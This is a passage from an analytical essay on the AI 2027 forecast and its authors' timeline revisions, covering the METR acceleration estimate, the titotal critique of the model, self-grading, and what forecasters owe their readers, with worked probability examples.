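In August, Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time, with a median of January 2029 for an Automated Coder. By November, he and the update's five other authors all thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025. By November Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Lifland moved his dates in July after correcting the group's forecasting model, and again in November when a new model gave later dates.

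In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier because AI's time horizon was growing faster than they had thought. They report that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two methods that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates "coding uplift", or how many times faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo thought AI already made them twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He guessed that this gain was doubling every five months and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20, which is a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His final median was earlier, partly because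 the full model lets the trend speed up.

The result is sensitive to his guesses. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would give November 2027. He chose five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, so his forecast and Lifland's aren't fully independent. If AI was making programmers only 4% faster, roughly the lowest figure he thought plausible, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

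All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence, but he had chosen the inputs to all three. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

#### The November revision

Everyone then changed their forecast dates in response to METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

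METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used that figure, which put events five months ahead of the scenario. Outsiders can't check all the reasoning, because METR's public report leaves out its evidence that growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up.

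Less than three months earlier, the chance of this much acceleration had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The group looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. It then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and in those futures the median date for an SAR was February 2027.

Filtering a model is not enough when it has just failed badly. Suppose a reader was 70% confident in the model in August and thought such acceleration had a 20% chance of happening if the model was wrong. The surprise should lower her confidence to about 32%. The group's simpler extrapolations, which mostly fall between July 2027 and mid-2028, support its new dates better than the filtered model does.

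Two critics saw other flaws in the revision. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, and that its findings don't show how quickly an SAR would lead to AI that can do everything else. People with long timelines often expect a delay between the two, because AI would still need data from other fields. This is a good objection to the group's 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028, but a weaker one to its date for an SAR. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought much of it should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their pace.

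### The year in the title

When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion" was already 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the group kept the 2027 date because it was still his most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change".

Writing a scenario can produce a date that is too early. Suppose events must pass through four stages, and each has a 50% chance of taking six months, a 25% chance of taking a year and a 25% chance of taking two years. A writer who picks the most likely length for each stage will get a total of two years. But there is only a 1 in 16 chance that all four stages go that fast, and both the median and the most likely total are four years.

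Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they tried to choose what they thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. It isn't clear that this approach made their date earlier, because they say 2027 was also the most likely year in their overall forecasts.

The date in the title confused press coverage of the group's new model. The Guardian reported that a leading expert had delayed the "possible destruction of humanity". Several newspapers compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with the new medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but a reader starting from 2027 would think it had moved three and a half. Some articles also attributed the forecast on the group's website to Kokotajlo,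 although it used Lifland's settings.

The AI Futures Project corrected these errors and made Kokotajlo's settings the default. It admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. They had been in a footnote on the scenario's front page, and the project didn't add a clarification to the main text until November 2025.

A year later they titled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The post's opening paragraphs give the odds and the assumption that nobody slows development, but the title omits both. The group had earlier criticised newspapers for implying it was confident of a date in 2027.

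### The group's grades for itself

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with what happened. They scored each measurable prediction by its pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario. The overall result was about 65%, which they raised to about 75% when more data came in. In August the group put it at 70–90%. These are some of the results:

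| | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| China brings its companies' AI projects together | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |
| China's lag behind the best American models | About 6 months | About 7 months |

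An average over such different predictions depends on how the grader calculates it. Lifland and Kokotajlo got figures from 58% to 84% from the same predictions, and thought the higher ones less reliable. An event that the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would move to August 2027 at a pace of 84% and to September 2028 at 58%.

The average also hides some very poor results. In August the group said its biggest error was in forecasting how prominent AI would become in public opinion, where the survey it used showed no progress. A more important shortfall was in how much AI speeds up AI research, since the rest of the scenario depends on that speed-up. The group estimated that it was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so its figures for the end of 2025 were close to where the scenario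 had started.

People who grade their own forecasts can be lenient without noticing. Lifland and Kokotajlo reduced this risk by publishing every prediction in a spreadsheet, so a critic who thinks revenue shouldn't count can leave it out. Most of their 2025 predictions were too fast, whereas Todd found that most forecasters had been too slow.

### The dispute over the model

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The forecasting model published with the scenario had only about 300 lines of code. Titotal mainly criticized its assumption that AI's time horizon might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

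This assumption has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … months, which never adds up to more than 40. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon within 40 months, whether it starts at 15 seconds or 15 hours. Ordinary exponential growth would produce only ten doublings in that time.

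The critic argued that the group had little evidence for such a curve and had omitted important variables from its model. The group updated the model in June 2025, but titotal (2025) said in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that most of the objections still applied.

In reply, the group apologised for a graph it had posted online, which didn't show a typical run of the model. It also dropped one of its arguments for faster-than-exponential growth and agreed that one benchmark perhaps didn't belong in the model. The wrong graph also affected the grading, because METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central run of the model but at only 66% of the pace on the graph.

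*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed titotal's work but said it sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. Titotal was right on the central point, though. In August 2026 the group itself called time horizons a method with "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagree about how much the growth in time horizons will accelerate, which can lead to vastly different dates.

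The flaw undermined the model more than it undermined the authors' personal forecasts. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder (a somewhat higher bar than an Automated Coder) was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he suspected the model contained mistakes he hadn't found. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that forecasters must also use judgment about questions such as whether current AI lacks something important. Refuting an argument for an early date also doesn't show that the date will be late.

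The critic's deeper complaint was that people were "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". One reader asked which less shoddy models to use instead. The question is reasonable, because anyone who plans a pension already assumes something about when AGI will arrive.

### What a missed date proves

Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, and another gives 20%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 4 to 1, because the second gave that outcome an 80% chance and the first gave it 20%. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the first by the same ratio. Neither outcome refutes either forecaster. A reader who had trusted them equally should become 80% confident in the one the evidence favours. A reader who had favoured the first by 9 to 1 should still favour the first by 9 to 4 if AGI doesn't arrive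 in time.

A year without AGI would be weak evidence against the original scenario, because Scott Alexander gave only about a 20% chance to events moving that fast. Compared with a sceptic who gave 5%, a miss would favour the sceptic by 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, while a hit would favour Alexander by 4 to 1. The group has taken a bigger risk with its November forecast. If "likely" means 65%, and a sceptic gives 5% to an SAR in 2027, a miss would favour the sceptic by 2.7 to 1.

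A forecaster might also keep missing and choosing a new date. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a December 2025 post addressed to effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good), made this complaint about AI timelines. It said "AI 2027, which was actually AI 2028, is now AI 2029", and compared such revisions to Elon Musk's yearly promises of self-driving Teslas.

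But postponing a date isn't always a mistake. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving each year, however long it has already taken, has a median about three years away. If AGI doesn't arrive this year, her median next year will still be about three years away. We should judge her by how unlikely the whole run of misses was by her own forecasts. She gave seven years without AGI a 21% chance, so that outcome wouldn't count much against her. If Musk was 80% sure each time, the chance of his missing seven times in a row was 1 in 78,000.

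Kokotajlo's dates don't follow Musk's pattern. His median was nearly ten years away in late 2020, about two and a half in January 2025, and almost five in January 2026. It moved earlier again just after the post appeared. The post accepts that moving a date can be reasonable, and suggests rethinking the question from the beginning after repeated moves. This is also good advice for people who keep moving their dates earlier.

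### What forecasters owe their readers

Readers can't judge a forecast without knowing what would make it correct. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones carefully, but it has changed the one it emphasizes from a superhuman coder to an Automated Coder to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so readers who compare its headline forecasts may be comparing dates for different milestones. A forecaster who adopts a new milestone should keep reporting the old one for a while, as the group does for AGI.

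An SAR is also hard to observe, because it depends on which option a company would prefer, and no company has to choose. People could therefore disagree in January 2028 about whether one exists. The group could avoid this by naming a visible sign or an outside judge in advance.

Forecasters should also publish the whole distribution. The value of this is clear from the group's August forecasts for an Automated Coder:

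| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early dates differ by five months and the late ones by 40 years. An official preparing for an emergency could use any of these forecasts, but the programmer's pension planning depends on the dates in the last column.

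Some AI companies make much vaguer public forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that the probability Anthropic gave its own prediction is unclear, because phrases such as "we expect" suggest more than 50% while other statements suggest less. A company this vague can take credit if the prediction comes true, and otherwise say it was only describing a possibility.

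It is harder to say in advance what would change a forecast, because nobody can list every possible piece of news. But a forecaster can publish odds for things that should happen along the way. The AI Futures Project's model gave a probability for each level of acceleration before METR's report came out, so anyone could see that the result was a 1-in-25 surprise or worse.

Recording revisions takes little effort, but forecasters have to do it when they make them. Lifland reconstructed his history years later and twice wrote that he had forgotten why he moved his date. The group also found that it had never settled whether its forecasts allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Its published materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed that they didn't. Since August all its forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so some of the older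 dates aren't strictly comparable with the new ones.

Readers should also know about a forecaster's interests. The AI Futures Project discloses that Jonas Vollmer, its chief operating officer, also helps manage an AI venture fund and philanthropic foundation. Such a fund could gain if the public expected faster progress. Reputation can also bias people, because a group famous for a scenario called *AI 2027* will look prescient if AGI arrives in 2027. Disclosure doesn't remove either bias, but it helps readers see where to check the reasoning most carefully.

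Forecasters can't correct every misleading headline. A forecaster can reasonably ignore one like Defense One's claim that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year" (Croxton 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*), which would be true whether the probability was 5% or 60%. When a major newspaper attributes the wrong number to her, she should ask for a correction and post the right number where readers will look. She has a stronger duty to correct confusion that her own title caused.

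These duties should grow with a forecaster's audience, so the programmer doesn't have to give her friend a spreadsheet. If the duties were so strict that careful people stopped publishing, the public would hear mostly from people who give dates without odds.

### Whether forecasters must live by their forecasts

In mid-2025, Val (2025) asked in *Consider chilling out in 2028* whether the timeline in *AI 2027* was an honest forecast or a date chosen to scare people. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, replied, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short". By then he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. Another commenter asked what had changed in so few months, and he explained that the group had finished its draft in December and spent the following months editing.

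In February 2024 he also said he expected to need his money within about three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. This is evidence that he believed his forecast, but it has no bearing on whether 2027 was a good estimate.

Someone who publishes a forecast should give readers an honest estimate and the reasons for it, but doesn't usually have to change how they live to match it. Requiring that would exclude forecasters who have children to support or who would do the same work whatever date they expected.

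A forecaster's own conduct matters more when she also gives advice. If she tells strangers to stop saving for retirement, she should say whether she has stopped and whether she has other money to live on. If she still saves heavily, she may have a good reason, but the people taking the risk deserve to hear it. Secret investments that pay off only if AGI is late would be worse, because they would suggest that she doesn't believe her published forecast.

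### Agreeing in advance to reconsider

Val's main proposal was that people who fear AI agree to pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the world in January 2028 still felt basically as it did in mid-2025. The agreement would be a kind of stop-loss order, which investors use to sell a share automatically if it falls to a chosen price, so that they don't have to decide in a panic.

The proposal rests on Val's suspicion that some frightened people are projecting old emotional pain onto a real danger, so the situation will always seem to them to be getting worse. Val also thinks that fear is useful in an emergency such as a house fire but exhausts people when the danger unfolds over decades.

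One commenter objected that most people with short timelines whom he knew thought AGI was most likely between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would not surprise them. Another pointed out that a late AGI could be just as dangerous as an early one. A third thought Val had the order backwards and that most people should take it easier now and work hardest as AGI gets close. Val replied that arguments about dates missed the point, which was to find out what people would observe if distress was driving their beliefs.

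Val was right to ask people to commit early, because after a forecast fails they can easily find reasons to carry on, some of them good. But "feels basically like it does today" is too vague to be a test. After the events of 2026, few people will think January 2028 feels like mid-2025, even if their fears turn out to be exaggerated. The theory about distress is also hard to test, as Val admits, and people can fear something for bad reasons even when it is dangerous.

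A usable commitment would name an event, a date and an action. Suppose the director of a charity thinks there is a 65% chance of an SAR in 2027 and spends 80% of her budget on projects that will finish by then. She could announce now that if there is no SAR by January 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, she will cut that share to 40% unless an outside panel finds a strong reason not to. She could do this and still worry about AI. Mowshowitz similarly warns against both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year.

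A reader of the post about the AI bubble objected that even a 10% chance of transformative AI this decade would justify the work effective altruists do on it. If so, a failed forecast that lowered someone's credence from 65% to 40% wouldn't be a reason to leave the field. Others replied that the money could reduce other dangers, such as nuclear war, and that some efforts to make AI safer could do harm. The director should therefore also state in her announcement what would persuade her that her projects weren't working.

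### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change how likely it is to come true. Governments alarmed by an early date may slow AI development, while investors or rival countries excited by it may speed it up.

Suppose the chance of AGI by some date is 70% if nobody is alarmed, but falls by four percentage points for every ten points in a famous forecaster's published probability. If she publishes 70%, the chance falls to 42%. Only a forecast of 50% would still be accurate after people reacted to it. Suppose instead that her forecast encourages a race, so the chance starts at 30% and rises by five points for every ten she publishes. If she publishes 30%, the chance rises to 45%, and only a forecast of 60% would still be accurate. Real forecasters don't know how strongly people will react, or even in which direction, so they can't calculate a correction.

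The AI Futures Project avoids part of the problem by assuming that nobody slows development. It argues that this is more informative than guessing how severe a slowdown might be, which is true for officials deciding whether to order a slowdown. The programmer needs a forecast that accounts for what those officials might decide. If she gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, her overall probability is 47.5%. Forecasters could help people like her by also publishing their odds of a slowdown.

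Conditional forecasts also make it easier to excuse a miss. Val foresaw that if *AI 2027* didn't come true, people might say its popularity had prevented it. Anyone who says this should be able to point to a training run that a company delayed or a law stopped, and show that the forecast influenced the decision. That excuse wouldn't work for 2025. Computing power grew mostly on the scenario's schedule and OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of it, so the slower progress on other measures doesn't look deliberate.

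There is little evidence that the scenario started a race, either. Its authors said it was "not a recommendation", and the consolidation of China's AI projects that they predicted for mid-2026 hadn't happened by August. A race could still begin in other ways. In its November update, the group warns that China could probably steal the recipe for an SAR, and an American official could take this as a reason either to slow down and improve security or to hurry.

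The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years before *AI 2027* appeared, so one more early date probably added little to the pressure to race. If independent forecasters stayed silent, governments would be left relying on the companies' dates. But a forecaster who wants a slowdown may be tempted to publish a 70% chance of AGI soon when she believes it is 50%. If readers suspected this, they would subtract 20 points from everyone's forecasts, including honest ones. She can argue for a slowdown just as openly while publishing 50%, since a 50% chance of AGI is already a strong reason to prepare for it.
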